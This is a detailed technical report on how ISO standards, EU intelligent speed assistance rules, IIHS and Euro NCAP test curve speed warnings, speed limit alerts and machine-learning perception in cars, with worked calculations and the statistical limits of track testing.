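A car can be within the speed limit and still be going too fast for the bend ahead. On a country road with a limit of 100 km/h, for example, a bend with a radius of 125 metres may be comfortable only up to 70 km/h. ISO 11067 covers warnings about bends. For speed limits, the main rules are the European Union's requirements for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that shows the driver the current limit and responds when the car exceeds it.

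### How a curve speed warning works

A typical system examines the road ahead on its digital map, up to what ISO calls the look-ahead distance. It finds the points where the road's radius is below a set value and calculates a threshold speed for each. It then selects the point the warning will be about, called the "target curvature point of interest". If the bend has a constant radius, this is where the bend begins.

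If the bend tightens, the critical point can be further on. ISO defines a minimum required deceleration, the constant braking that would bring the car down to the threshold speed by the time it reaches a given point:

*a* = (*v*² − *v*ₜ²) / (2(*S* − *vT*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*ₜ the threshold speed, *S* the distance to the point and *T* the driver's reaction time. Suppose a car is travelling at 27.8 metres per second (100 km/h) and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. A bend begins 100 metres ahead with a radius of 250 metres, then tightens to 80 metres after another 60 metres. If the designer allows a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the threshold speeds are 99 and 56 km/h. The car needs to brake at only 0.2 metres per second squared for the first point but at 2.3 for the second, so a system that looked only at the start of the bend would warn far too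 late.

#### An example with a 125-metre radius

The highest speed for a bend comes from the formula used in the ACC curve test, √(*aR*). With a permitted sideways acceleration (*a*) of 3 metres per second squared and a radius (*R*) of 125 metres, the highest speed is √(3 × 125) = 19.4 metres per second (70 km/h). ISO sets the warning threshold below this maximum, but the example uses 19.4 to keep the numbers simple.

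At 27.8 metres per second, the car covers 42 metres while the driver reacts. Slowing to 19.4 metres per second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes another (27.8² − 19.4²) ÷ (2 × 2) = 99 metres. The warning therefore has to come about 141 metres before the bend, or 5.1 seconds at the car's current speed. The next table shows the effect of a later warning.

| Warning distance | Braking needed to reach 70 km/h | Speed at the bend if the driver brakes at 2 m/s² | Sideways acceleration at that speed |
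|---|---|---|---|
| 141 m | 2.0 m/s² | 70 km/h | 3.0 m/s² |
| 120 m | 2.5 m/s² | 77 km/h | 3.7 m/s² |
| 100 m | 3.4 m/s² | 84 km/h | 4.3 m/s² |
| 80 m | 5.2 m/s² | 90 km/h | 5.0 m/s² |

The manufacturer chooses the warning time, but ISO sets a minimum that accounts for the excess speed and the driver's reaction delay. ISO also caps the threshold speed. Its list of symbols includes no maximum warning time or minimum threshold speed, so a system that warned drivers about bends they were taking comfortably could probably still conform.

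#### Banking, grip and map errors

A road that tilts towards the inside of a bend supplies part of the sideways force. *OpenLKA* (2025), a paper on a dataset of lane keeping recordings, gives the adjusted sideways acceleration as *v*²/*R* minus the road's tilt times gravity. In the example, a 5% tilt towards the inside raises the highest speed from 70 to 75 km/h, and the same tilt towards the outside lowers it to 64 km/h. ISO 11067 has no symbol for banking or grip. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car would slide off the example bend at about 56 km/h, before reaching the threshold.

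Errors in the map can have as large an effect. A digital map stores a road as a series of points, and the software has to work out the radius from them. Suppose three points on the 125-metre bend are about 20 metres apart, and the middle one is 40 centimetres too far towards the inside. The circle through them has a radius of about 166 metres, so the threshold rises to 80 km/h. At that speed, the sideways acceleration on the real bend is 4 metres per second squared instead of 3. Software can reduce such errors by fitting a curve through more points.

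A position error of 10 metres along the road gives the driver only 0.4 seconds less to react. Choosing the wrong road is more serious. At a tight motorway exit, a system that wrongly predicts the driver will leave gives a false warning, and one that wrongly predicts the driver will stay on the motorway gives no warning of the curve.

Standardland's *ISO 11067* (2015), a Czech summary of the standard, explains that if two bends have the same radius, the one that turns through a smaller angle is less dangerous. One reason is that the driver can follow a gentler curve than the road does. A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side can follow a path with a radius of about 236 metres through a 20-degree bend with a radius of 125 metres. In a 90-degree bend of the same radius, the widest path has a radius of only 130 metres. The standard therefore includes a method for calculating the smallest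 angle that matters.

### The tests in ISO 11067

Standardland describes tests on a flat, dry and clean asphalt or concrete surface, in the open so that satellite reception is good. If the system uses a digital map, the laboratory loads a map of the test track. The standard includes example layouts for single bends with radii under 40 metres and over 200 metres.

In Test B, the bend can be virtual, existing only in the map the software uses. The car drives along a real surface towards the virtual bend, and the laboratory checks that the right map is loaded. This lets testers simulate approaching a tight bend at high speed without any risk of leaving the track.

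For each warning, the laboratory records the time and the car's position and speed, and it must be able to recover these data from equipment other than the warning system. The test report must also give that equipment's accuracy, the actual shape of the track and the location of the target point. The full text of the standard sets out the steps and pass criteria. In the example, testers who recorded a warning 100 metres before the bend could calculate a warning time of 3.6 seconds and compare it with ISO's minimum.

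When two bends are close together, an outside tester can't tell which one a warning concerns, because the manufacturer chooses both the warning time and the algorithm. ISO therefore checks whether the warning came before the latest permitted point for each bend.

A pass is good evidence that the system calculates correctly from a correct map, but it does not show whether the map in a customer's car is correct, because the laboratory supplied its own. A laboratory could check the customer's map by driving public roads at legal speeds, logging the radius and threshold that the system calculates for each bend, and comparing them with surveyed values.

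Testers should also check what the driver sees when the system has no data. According to Standardland's summary, the car must inform the driver if a fault makes the system unavailable, and the owner's manual should mention that hills and buildings can interfere with positioning. The summary mentions no such alert for missing map data. Without one, a driver approaching an unmapped bend can't tell whether the lack of a warning means the speed is safe. The curve speed warning can be a light, a sound, something the driver feels, or a combination.

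### ISO has no equivalent for speed limits

ISO appears to have no performance standard for speed limit alerts and no project to write one. The closest document is ISO/TS 17426, *Contextual speeds* (2016), which ISO confirmed in 2022. It specifies a service that sends vehicles legal or advisory speeds for particular road sections, times and conditions such as weather. A supplier could conform to it without showing how often a car displays the right limit, so buyers who want that tested have to look to the EU rules.

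### What the EU system must show and do

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958*, which has applied since July 2022, sets the type-approval requirements for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). It distinguishes the applicable speed limit, which is the legal limit, from the perceived speed limit, which the system determines from signs, map data or roadside signals.

The car must show the perceived speed limit in the driver's direct field of view, at least whenever the speedometer reading exceeds it. If the system has no reliable limit, a separate signal must show this, and any assumed limit must have a question mark beside it.

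The manufacturer then chooses between warning the driver and controlling the speed. A warning can be a flashing light followed by a sound, a flashing light followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal, or a stiffer pedal alone. With a flashing light, the flashing must start within 1.5 seconds. At a constant speed, the sound or pedal feedback follows after a delay that depends on the excess:

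| Speedometer speed | Delay before the sound or pedal feedback |
|---|---|
| Above the limit | 6 s |
| At least 10% above | 5 s |
| At least 20% above | 4 s |
| At least 30% above | 3 s |

The system also has up to 2 seconds after passing a sign to determine the new limit. A driver who enters a 30 km/h zone at 50 km/h may therefore travel for 5 seconds, or 69 metres, before hearing a warning. A curve speed warning, by contrast, has to come before the bend.

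To avoid annoying drivers, the European Commission limits the sound to 5 seconds. It can't start again until something changes, such as the car dropping below the limit and exceeding it again, or passing a sign with a lower limit. Until then, a driver can keep speeding without hearing it. The driver can also switch the system off, but it must come back on the next time the car starts.

If the manufacturer chooses speed control, the system reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake, but it must not slow the vehicle at more than 3 metres per second squared. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. A misread sign matters more here than in a system that only warns. If the software reads an 80 km/h limit on a 130 km/h motorway, it could slow a car from 130 to 80 km/h in 4.6 seconds, when drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

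### Sign tests and the 400-kilometre drive

#### Signs the system has not seen before

In the first test, the car drives past at least three different signs showing a numerical limit, including ordinary and electronic ones. The technical service, a test organisation that works for the approval authority, chooses and places the signs. Their positions must not be in the car's map, so the system has to read them or get the information in real time, as it would at roadworks. The system passes if it shows the right limit within 2 seconds for every sign.

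The signs are easy to read. They must be undamaged and uncovered, only one may be in view at a time, and the driver must have a clear view of each for at least 1 second. The European Commission also excludes blinding sunlight and weather that obscures signs, such as fog or heavy rain. A second test uses at least three signs that either imply a speed limit without stating it or cancel a limit.

Further tests check how the system responds. For systems with a flashing light, testers drive past a sign at four speeds, from just above the new limit to as much as 38% above it, and time the warnings. They repeat one run with the system switched off to confirm that it gives no warning, and another with cruise control if the car has it. For speed control, the car accelerates towards limits of 50, 80 and 130 km/h, and its average speed over 20 seconds must settle between the limit and 5 km/h below it.

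#### The share of distance with the right limit

The other sign test is a drive of 400 kilometres on public roads. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads, and motorways or similar roads must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% must be in the dark. The route is a single loop, and a stretch repeated in the same direction doesn't count twice. The score is

correct distance ÷ total distance × 100%

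and the car must reach at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. Testers may stop after 300 kilometres if the score has been steady, within 5% either way, for the last 50.

The drive measures how often the system is right across many ordinary road signs, among lorries, trees and advertising. A track test with three signs can't measure this. A system that gets the limit right 87% of the time, below the required 90%, would have a 66% chance of reading all three track signs correctly. On the drive, if each kilometre were an independent trial, it would have only about a 4% chance of reaching 90%.

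In practice, a car that misses a motorway sign may show the wrong limit until the next one. If each error lasts 5 kilometres, the drive contains only 80 independent trials, and the same system passes about 27% of the time. The regulation requires no margin for this uncertainty, so an assessor should ask for the number and length of the errors as well as the percentage.

A system can score 90% and show the wrong limit for 40 kilometres of a 400-kilometre route. Up to 20 of those kilometres could fall within the route's 100 urban kilometres, which would mean about 40 wrong limits out of 200 if urban limits changed every 500 metres. At the same overall error rate, an owner who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would see the wrong limit for 1,500 kilometres.

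Errors also count equally whatever their size or direction. Showing 50 km/h in a 30 zone lowers the score as much as showing 30 in a 50 zone, although the first error causes missed warnings and the second causes false ones.

The European Commission also appears to count only stretches where the signs were in good condition and visible, or where a national limit applied, towards the score. The system gets credit for matching the response that an official catalogue lists for a sign, even if the legal limit is different. Where a limit depends on something like rain or the time of day, the system may assume the most common conditions.

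The manufacturer, the technical service and the authority agree on the outline of the route before the drive, so the manufacturer could check its map along it in advance. The technical service may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the route. One route can't represent the signs of every EU country. For signs the route doesn't cover, the manufacturer submits documents showing that it has identified and analysed difficult situations. The numerical test is strong evidence for the roads driven, but for other countries the approval depends largely on these documents.

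The manufacturer must maintain the required accuracy for 14 years after the car is built. It must make map updates available at least once a year, free for the first 7 years, and may charge for them after that. An owner who doesn't pay could have an increasingly inaccurate map for the remaining 7 years.

### Acceptance and effect on speed

Field trials show that speed alerts can reduce speeding. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) summarises the largest trial, in which several thousand Swedish drivers used different kinds of ISA for more than a year. Speeding violations fell with every kind. In a US study, frequent speeders drove with a system that warned them at 8 mph (13 km/h) over the limit, and they exceeded that threshold less often than before.

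The US drivers were volunteers, so they may have been more willing than others to heed a warning. The Swedish trials ran from 1999 to 2002, before cars commonly read signs with neural networks. They are good evidence that drivers respond to alerts, but not that drivers will keep responding to a system that is sometimes wrong.

In a 2025 IIHS survey, more than 60% of US drivers said they would accept a system with audible and visual warnings, and about half said they would accept one that slowed the car. Drivers may act differently after a month of false alarms than they say they would in a survey. Better evidence could come from the EU, where manufacturers have to report how much people drive with ISA switched on and how often they override the limit. The European Commission required authorities to send it the combined figures at least every six months for two years from July 2024. These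 figures cover ordinary owners rather than trial volunteers.

### The IIHS draft protocol

The IIHS draft, dated June 2026, is for rating cars in the United States and has four assessments. In the first, testers switch the system off, restart the car and check that the system has come back on.

In the second test, the car passes two signs at least 152 metres apart, the higher limit first, and cameras record whether and how the car displays the change. The third and fourth tests check the warnings after a 25 mph (40 km/h) sign and a 45 mph (72 km/h) sign. The car passes each sign at 5 to 9, then 10 to 14, then 15 to 19 mph above the limit, and each run continues for 30 seconds. Testers repeat the runs three times.

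Some cars let the driver choose how far above the limit the warnings start. Testers select the largest margin, restart the car and test it with whatever setting is then active. A car that keeps a 15 mph margin after the restart may give no warning at the two lower speeds, so the test can reveal a setting that would let an owner silence most warnings permanently.

All the runs take place on a straight, flat track in more than 2,000 lux, with no rain, snow or fog. If the car is driving into the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. IIHS uses a closed track so that its drivers don't have to speed on public roads, but in the second assessment the car is not meant to exceed the posted limit until it reaches the lower limit sign, and a road drive like the EU's requires no speeding at all. Without a road drive, the protocol can test how a car warns the driver after reading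 a clean sign in daylight, but it can't measure how often the car misreads signs in ordinary traffic.

The draft also has no separate procedure for systems that get limits only from a map, although IIHS acknowledges that some do. A map-only system can't respond to a temporary sign on a test track unless someone adds that sign's limit to its map. After a first round of testing, IIHS will decide how to turn the results into ratings.

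## What a passed test does not show about machine-learning perception

IIHS's draft test for speed limit alerts uses clean signs in daylight, and most of ISO's tests for the other functions also take place in conditions that make perception easy. A pass is evidence of how the car behaves in those conditions. Whether it would behave the same way in rain, at roadworks or behind an odd-looking trailer depends largely on its perception software, and ISO's function standards contain little about that software.

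### No minimum for what the sensors detect

ISO's standards on ACC, lane keeping and lane centring set no specific requirements for sensor performance. ISO 11270 therefore sets no minimum rate for detecting lane markings and no limit on how often a camera may mistake a tar seam for one. The standard defines minimum functionality as passing its test procedure, so a camera that worked only on the test track would satisfy that clause.

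ISO sets no minimum for availability either. A lane keeping system must locate the car relative to the markings before it becomes active, and it returns to stand-by when it can't. ISO's description of these states doesn't limit how much of a journey the system may spend in stand-by, so a system can conform whether it is active for 40% of a motorway journey or 95%. A buyer who wants a minimum has to put it in the contract and name the roads on which to measure it.

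ISO 22839 requires AEB systems to respond to "detected licensable motor vehicles", from motorcycles to heavy lorries. Read literally, this does not require a system to brake for an unusual lorry that it fails to detect. The standard does require detection within a zone ahead of the car, but the test for this uses a specified target. It also requires a response when part of the vehicle ahead is hidden from the sensors, but its contents list shows no test with a partly hidden target.

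### Losing the lane is not a failure

ISO 21717 and ISO 11270 define a failure as a lasting malfunction, so a camera that loses the lane in bad weather or on worn markings hasn't failed. The definition is sensible because the car must tell the driver when a failure makes lane keeping unavailable, and reporting a fault in every rainstorm would send owners to a garage unnecessarily. But it suits hardware better than a trained network. A network that misses a faded line isn't malfunctioning, because it is computing exactly what its weights specify. If it could never detect such lines, it hasn't lost any performance either, so even a permanent weakness isn't a failure.

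Suppose a low sun washes out the left-hand line in the camera's image. What happens next depends on the network's output:

- If the network finds no line and the system needs one, lane keeping returns to stand-by. The steering must fade out smoothly and the display must normally change, but the car need not report a fault.
- If the car also has lane departure warning, the display only has to show whether at least one of the two systems is active. It could look the same after lane keeping has stopped.
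- If the network mistakes a shadow or a repair seam for the line, it reports a lane position that looks valid. Lane keeping stays active and may steer the wrong way.

Mistaking a seam for a line is the most dangerous of these outcomes, because the driver gets no warning until the car changes course. A laboratory can look for such errors by driving on roads with seams and half-erased lines and comparing the lane position the system reports with the surveyed position.

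### Conditions and targets the tests leave out

ISO 11270 excludes stretches of road with "temporary or irregular lane markings", such as roadworks. Old lines may still show beside the temporary ones, and narrow lanes leave less room for error. A system that followed the old lines towards a barrier could still conform to the standard. Snow-covered markings don't count as visible either, because ISO limits that term to markings the driver can see directly.

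ISO 22839 limits both its performance requirements and its tests to driving on "clean, smooth, dry pavement", so a car whose AEB never worked in the rain could conform. In rain, drops and spray blur the camera's view, and the wet road lengthens the stopping distance. If the friction coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a car needs 20 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 11, so the system has to recognise an obstacle from nearly twice as far away.

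The usual visibility limit also keeps fog out of the tests. China's version of the ACC standard and Euro NCAP's protocols both require horizontal visibility of more than 1 kilometre. If visibility is defined as the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the horizon falls to 5%, an object 100 metres away keeps at least 74% of its contrast under this limit. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, it keeps about 14%. A track result does not show how a network trained mostly on clear images would perform in such fog.

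The tests also use few kinds of target. A laboratory typically has a soft replica of a small or medium-sized car, a motorcycle or bicycle target, and dummies of one adult and one child. Real roads also contain overturned lorries, trailers loaded with timber and people carrying ladders.

A daytime test on an empty track represents only some of the crashes that pedestrian AEB is supposed to prevent. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes in which a car and a pedestrian, both travelling straight, crossed paths. Of 1,017 such crashes in Germany, 41% had an obstruction present, and 28% happened at night, dusk or dawn. Of 79 fatal crashes of this type in Sweden, 57% happened in those lighting conditions.

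### Why the gaps matter more for a trained network

ISO's older test targets rest on the assumption, reasonable for simple sensors, that a system that passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones. Radar software that reports every echo above a fixed strength, for example, should detect strong reflectors at 100 metres if it detects a weak one there. Difficulty for a neural network does not follow a single scale like echo strength. Reflective strips make a pedestrian easier for drivers to see, yet two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests never slowed for a dummy wearing them.

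A network's errors depend on its training data. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so rare objects have little influence. Suppose a developer has a million labelled vehicles, of which 100 are overturned lorries. Missing every overturned lorry would raise the network's error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. The developer would hardly notice the increase without measuring errors on overturned lorries separately, and a track test with an upright soft car can't reveal the failure.

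Small changes to a scene can also produce large changes in behaviour. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image, but no two approaches produce the same images. If the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, a slightly different shadow can push the score below the threshold, and the software drops the pedestrian from that frame. The system may then brake too late or not at all. If the car passes the test with a score of 0.52, the report looks the same as it would with a score of 0.95.

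#### Tuning to the test

Developers know the test targets in advance, so they can buy the same soft dummy car, film it from every angle and add the images to the training data. The network will then recognise the target more reliably, whether or not it gets better at recognising real cars. Developers can also adjust the braking software to suit the published speeds and positions.

In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's technical work on driver assistance, accuses some manufacturers of optimising their systems for Euro NCAP's tests instead of for real traffic, though he credits others with a thorough approach. He says small variations in the tests have "a tremendous effect" on performance.

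Palao named no manufacturer and gave no figures, so an outsider can't tell how common the practice is. A system can also be sensitive to small changes even if no one tuned it to a test. In either case the score overstates how well the car will do outside the test, so the cause matters little to a buyer.

#### Software updates

An update can change a network's behaviour in situations the developer did not intend to affect. Engineers who change one rule in a conventional program can often trace which other parts depend on it, but retraining a network adjusts weights that it uses for almost every image.

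Suppose a car's perception software misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images before an update and 150 after it. The update may have fixed 120 of the old errors and introduced 70 new ones. The software would then miss fewer pedestrians overall, but it would miss 70 that it used to detect, and some of them may resemble the dummy in an earlier track test. The contents lists of ISO 11270, ISO 15622, ISO 21717 and ISO 22839 include no clause on retesting after a software change. A test report should therefore identify the software version, and a buyer should treat the result as evidence about that version only.

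### How many clean runs are enough

A laboratory that repeats a test seven times without a failure has shown less than it may seem. If the car fails each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a failure rate is compatible with the result if it would produce a clean series at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate is

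*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For seven runs this is 35%. The car probably doesn't fail that often, but seven runs are too few to rule it out, because a car that failed on a third of its runs would still pass all seven about once in 17 attempts.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean runs needed to show that the failure rate is below a chosen value. The last column of the table allows for one failure.

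| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If each run takes ten minutes to set up and drive, 299 runs take about six working days and 2,995 take about 62. Those figures cover one scenario at one speed, and the whole series would have to start again after a software update. Track testing alone therefore can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time.

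#### Repeating one scene

Even 2,995 runs without a failure show little about other scenes if they all took place in the same one. Suppose a system always fails in one type of scene out of ten and never fails in the other nine, so its failure rate across all ten types is 10%. A laboratory that picks one type at random and repeats it 299 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the system fails less than 1% of the time. If it instead picked 29 scenes at random and ran each once, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

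Repeating a test is still useful for measuring how much the result varies with brake temperature, timing or a few centimetres of position, but it can't replace testing in different scenes. The formula gives a valid answer about real roads only if the laboratory draws its scenes at random from the situations that drivers meet, but ISO's function standards fix the scenes in advance.

### Experiments outside the usual conditions

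*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP's laboratories tested four cars with small variations in the test scenarios before the programme changed its protocols. In the basic pedestrian scenario, an adult dummy ran across the road from the far side. The laboratories then added a parked car, traffic cones, a speed bump or a second pedestrian, changed the dummy's clothing, or stopped its legs from moving. In another series, the car approached a stationary soft car, which the laboratories turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees in some runs.

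Some cars that scored well in the basic scenarios braked much less effectively after a minor change, such as cones along the car's path or a parked car at the roadside. The team reported the share of runs affected in four broad bands, from none to all, and called the work exploratory and qualitative. The trials are good evidence that a car can score well and still have such weaknesses, but four cars are too few to show how common these weaknesses are.

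Changes meant to test the car's decisions, such as a different target speed, heading or starting position, generally reduced performance more often than changes meant to test perception. A laboratory that suspects that the neural network is causing poor performance should therefore check the braking logic too.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested the sensors separately from the braking. They fitted a saloon with a production-type radar and an automotive camera with its own recognition software. Robots drove the car towards targets, and satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres gave the true distance. They compared each sensor's output with the true values in standard runs and in altered runs.

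Darkness affected the camera most, making it detect targets less often and misjudge their distance and speed more. When the target car stood at an angle, the camera misjudged its distance at shorter range and missed it more often at 100 to 150 metres. ACC that brakes gently from 108 km/h would need to recognise a stopped car from about that distance or further. The radar was almost unaffected, apart from larger errors in the angled car's sideways position and slight distance errors in a few other tests.

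These results may overstate the sensors' performance, because the matching rule was generous. Perez and colleagues discarded a detection only if it was more than 5 metres from the target and the error was more than 15% of the distance to the target. At 100 metres, a detection 14 metres from the target still counted. The study used only one camera and one radar, so other models could do better or worse.

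The team concluded that makers can meet most of Euro NCAP's new requirements by recalibrating the control software, a one-time cost, without fitting better sensors to every car. This is plausible for small changes in a target's speed or position but much less convincing for darkness, because control software can't react to a vehicle the camera has not detected.

Neither experiment included rain, fog or low sun. Palao and colleagues also couldn't systematically measure how changes in lane markings affect lane support. Perez and colleagues didn't vary the target's appearance because developers train perception software to recognise real people and vehicles, but laboratories test it with artificial ones. This problem affects any track test of a neural network. If the network misses a dummy in unusual clothing, it may also miss real people dressed that way, or the clothing may have made the dummy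 look less like a person. To find out which, a laboratory would need recordings of real people in the same clothing.

### The case for technology-neutral minimums

ISO has good reasons for leaving sensors out. An outcome test, such as whether the car slows before it reaches the target, also works for sensors not yet invented. Detailed sensor requirements go out of date, as the reflectors in ISO 15622 show. ISO also presents ISO 15622 as a system-level standard that other standards can extend for particular sensors, and ISO 21717 contains a similar statement. ISO 22839 explicitly lets manufacturers exceed its braking minimums.

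Palao and colleagues defend Euro NCAP's outcome tests on similar grounds. They argue that consumers gain little from learning whether the camera or the braking logic caused a crash, and that the two are becoming harder to separate. They expect carmakers to use non-deterministic AI for decisions as well as perception, which would make it even harder to trace a bad outcome to one component.

These arguments justify testing the whole car, but not testing it only in good conditions. A test of braking for a soft car is as technology-neutral in heavy rain as in the dry. The better argument for dry tracks is repeatability. Two laboratories can't easily produce the same rain or the same low sun, and a manufacturer whose car failed at one laboratory could reasonably object. A pass/fail standard therefore needs controlled conditions, and evidence about uncontrolled ones has to come from other sources.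 ISO 21448 gives manufacturers a method for producing that evidence.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

Euro NCAP (2025) called its new protocols the largest revision since it introduced its overall rating in 2009. They apply to a voluntary consumer rating, so a car can be on sale and conform to every ISO standard without having undergone these tests.

#### More positions and speeds

The main change in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) is a much larger set of possible tests. The old scenario with a braking car ahead had four cases, while the new protocol has a grid of 11 speeds and seven sideways positions. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform in each cell, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection, with three to five cells per scenario from the standard range and two from the extended range, which has higher speeds or less overlap between the vehicles.

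Random selection makes it harder to tune a car to the tests and makes the statistics more useful. The protocol calls for 79 checks in the standard range, excluding the head-on scenarios, which Euro NCAP considers too risky to check routinely on a track. If a car matched its predicted result at the first attempt in all 79, the share of wrong predictions, averaged over the scenarios, would be below about 4% at 95% confidence. Repeating one test 79 times would not support that conclusion about the other tests.

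The rules for retests weaken this evidence. If a car does worse than predicted in an ordinary check, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that falls short on one run in five would still pass such a check 93% of the time. To judge the results, a reader needs to know how many checks required extra runs.

#### Robustness layers

Euro NCAP also adds "robustness layers", controlled changes to a standard scenario. Layers for "decision and control" vary the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading, or replace the robot with a human driver before the system reacts. Euro NCAP picks one at random for each scenario, and the laboratory tests it on the track. If the car does worse than predicted, it loses credit for that layer in that scenario. If this happens with the same layer in two scenarios involving the same kind of road user, the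 car loses credit for that layer in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

Euro NCAP's layers for perception cover unusual vehicles, different clothing, rain, fog, dirt, darkness, glare, roadside clutter and obstructions. For these, Euro NCAP relies mainly on data that manufacturers collect on public roads. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), it asks manufacturers to describe the sensors, the method and the dataset, and to give evidence that the software classifies objects correctly. Euro NCAP can ask for a track check in darkness or headlamp glare, or with clutter or obstructions, but the protocol provides for none in rain, fog or low sun, or with unusual vehicles or clothing.

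The standard track runs still take place in conditions as easy for the sensors as before. The surface must be dry, with visibility above 1 kilometre and daylight above 2,000 lux. In direct sunlight, the car may not drive towards the sun or away from it. For weather and sun glare, the manufacturer only has to show that the function remains available, meaning it can still detect and classify objects. Palao and colleagues accept some loss of performance in these conditions. A car could therefore earn the points for rain even if its AEB brakes later in the wet.

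Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect and call the arrangement transitional. A manufacturer chooses which roads to record and has an interest in the result. An assessor validating a particular car can ask the manufacturer for the same file and check how many hours of rain, fog and low sun it contains, in which countries they were recorded, and how the manufacturer counted missed objects.

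Where track checks are possible, manufacturers can study the set-ups beforehand. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives dimensions for 18 clutter layouts, four obstructions and two arrangements with oncoming headlamps. One set-up has a street light pole 23 centimetres thick, between 1 and 1.5 metres in front of the pedestrian's path. Others use litter bins, bollards, parked bicycles or a dark SUV. A manufacturer could tune its system to all 24 set-ups, but at some point it becomes easier to build a system that handles clutter in general. Laboratories need the exact dimensions to get comparable results, so manufacturers will inevitably know some of the test conditions in advance.

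Euro NCAP lists eight perception layers but, as Petersson and colleagues point out, changes only one at a time. Real scenes combine them, as when a pedestrian in dark clothing steps out from behind a van in the rain. The eight layers form 28 pairs, and a system that handles every layer separately could still fail on some pairs.

#### How much the layers count

In the frontal and lane departure tests, about 80% of the points depend on the standard range, 10% on the extended range and 10% on the robustness layers. For a stationary car ahead, the layers are worth 0.15 of the 1.5 points. Palao and colleagues concede that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, but they expect the layers to carry more weight in future protocols. The next update is due in 2029. Until then, a buyer who wants to know how a car copes with variation can check the robustness scores separately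 from the stars.

The protocols therefore do much to widen the narrow range of speeds and positions used in tests, but little to cover bad weather, glare and unusual objects. The check on speed limit displays is more realistic. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), the programme now tests their accuracy on public roads as well as on the track. On a similar drive, testers could count how often lane keeping loses the markings in rain or at roadworks, without staging a crash. The drive would reveal much less about AEB, because a few hundred kilometres of ordinary driving may not include a single emergency.

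## Finding and testing the conditions in which perception fails (ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800)

A low sun can blind a car's camera and keep the AEB from braking even though nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses (ISO, 2022). ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, instead covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends both standards to components that use AI, mainly machine learning.

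### Which standard covers what

| Cause of the hazard | Example in a camera-based AEB | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A memory error changes the network's weights | ISO 26262 |
| Weakness without a fault | The network takes a shadow for a vehicle | ISO 21448 |
| Weakness that comes from the training | The training data contain few images facing a low sun | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 |

A camera-based system needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, but notes that a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448.

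Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). Together, the ratings give either a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The process can be long even for one function. For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) derives five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements for a generic lane centring system.

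An assessor should not accept a QM rating under ISO 26262 as a reason to skip ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving system meant only for motorways. The car is on a road beside a motorway, but the software wrongly determines that it is on the motorway and offers to take over the steering. The team, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, rated the hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver is responsible and the situation is uncommon. Rating exposure one step higher would have raised the hazard from QM to level A. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because it could cause injury and drivers could not always control it.

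ISO is revising ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working draft stage on 3 July 2026, and the draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 is on definitions and Part 2 is on general requirements. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning. Until ISO publishes these texts, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 remain current.

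### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a tree's shadow that the AEB correctly ignores | Area 4: an odd scene that nobody has considered but the AEB handles |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a low sun that hides a stopped car from the camera | Area 3: a scene that nobody has considered and the AEB gets wrong |

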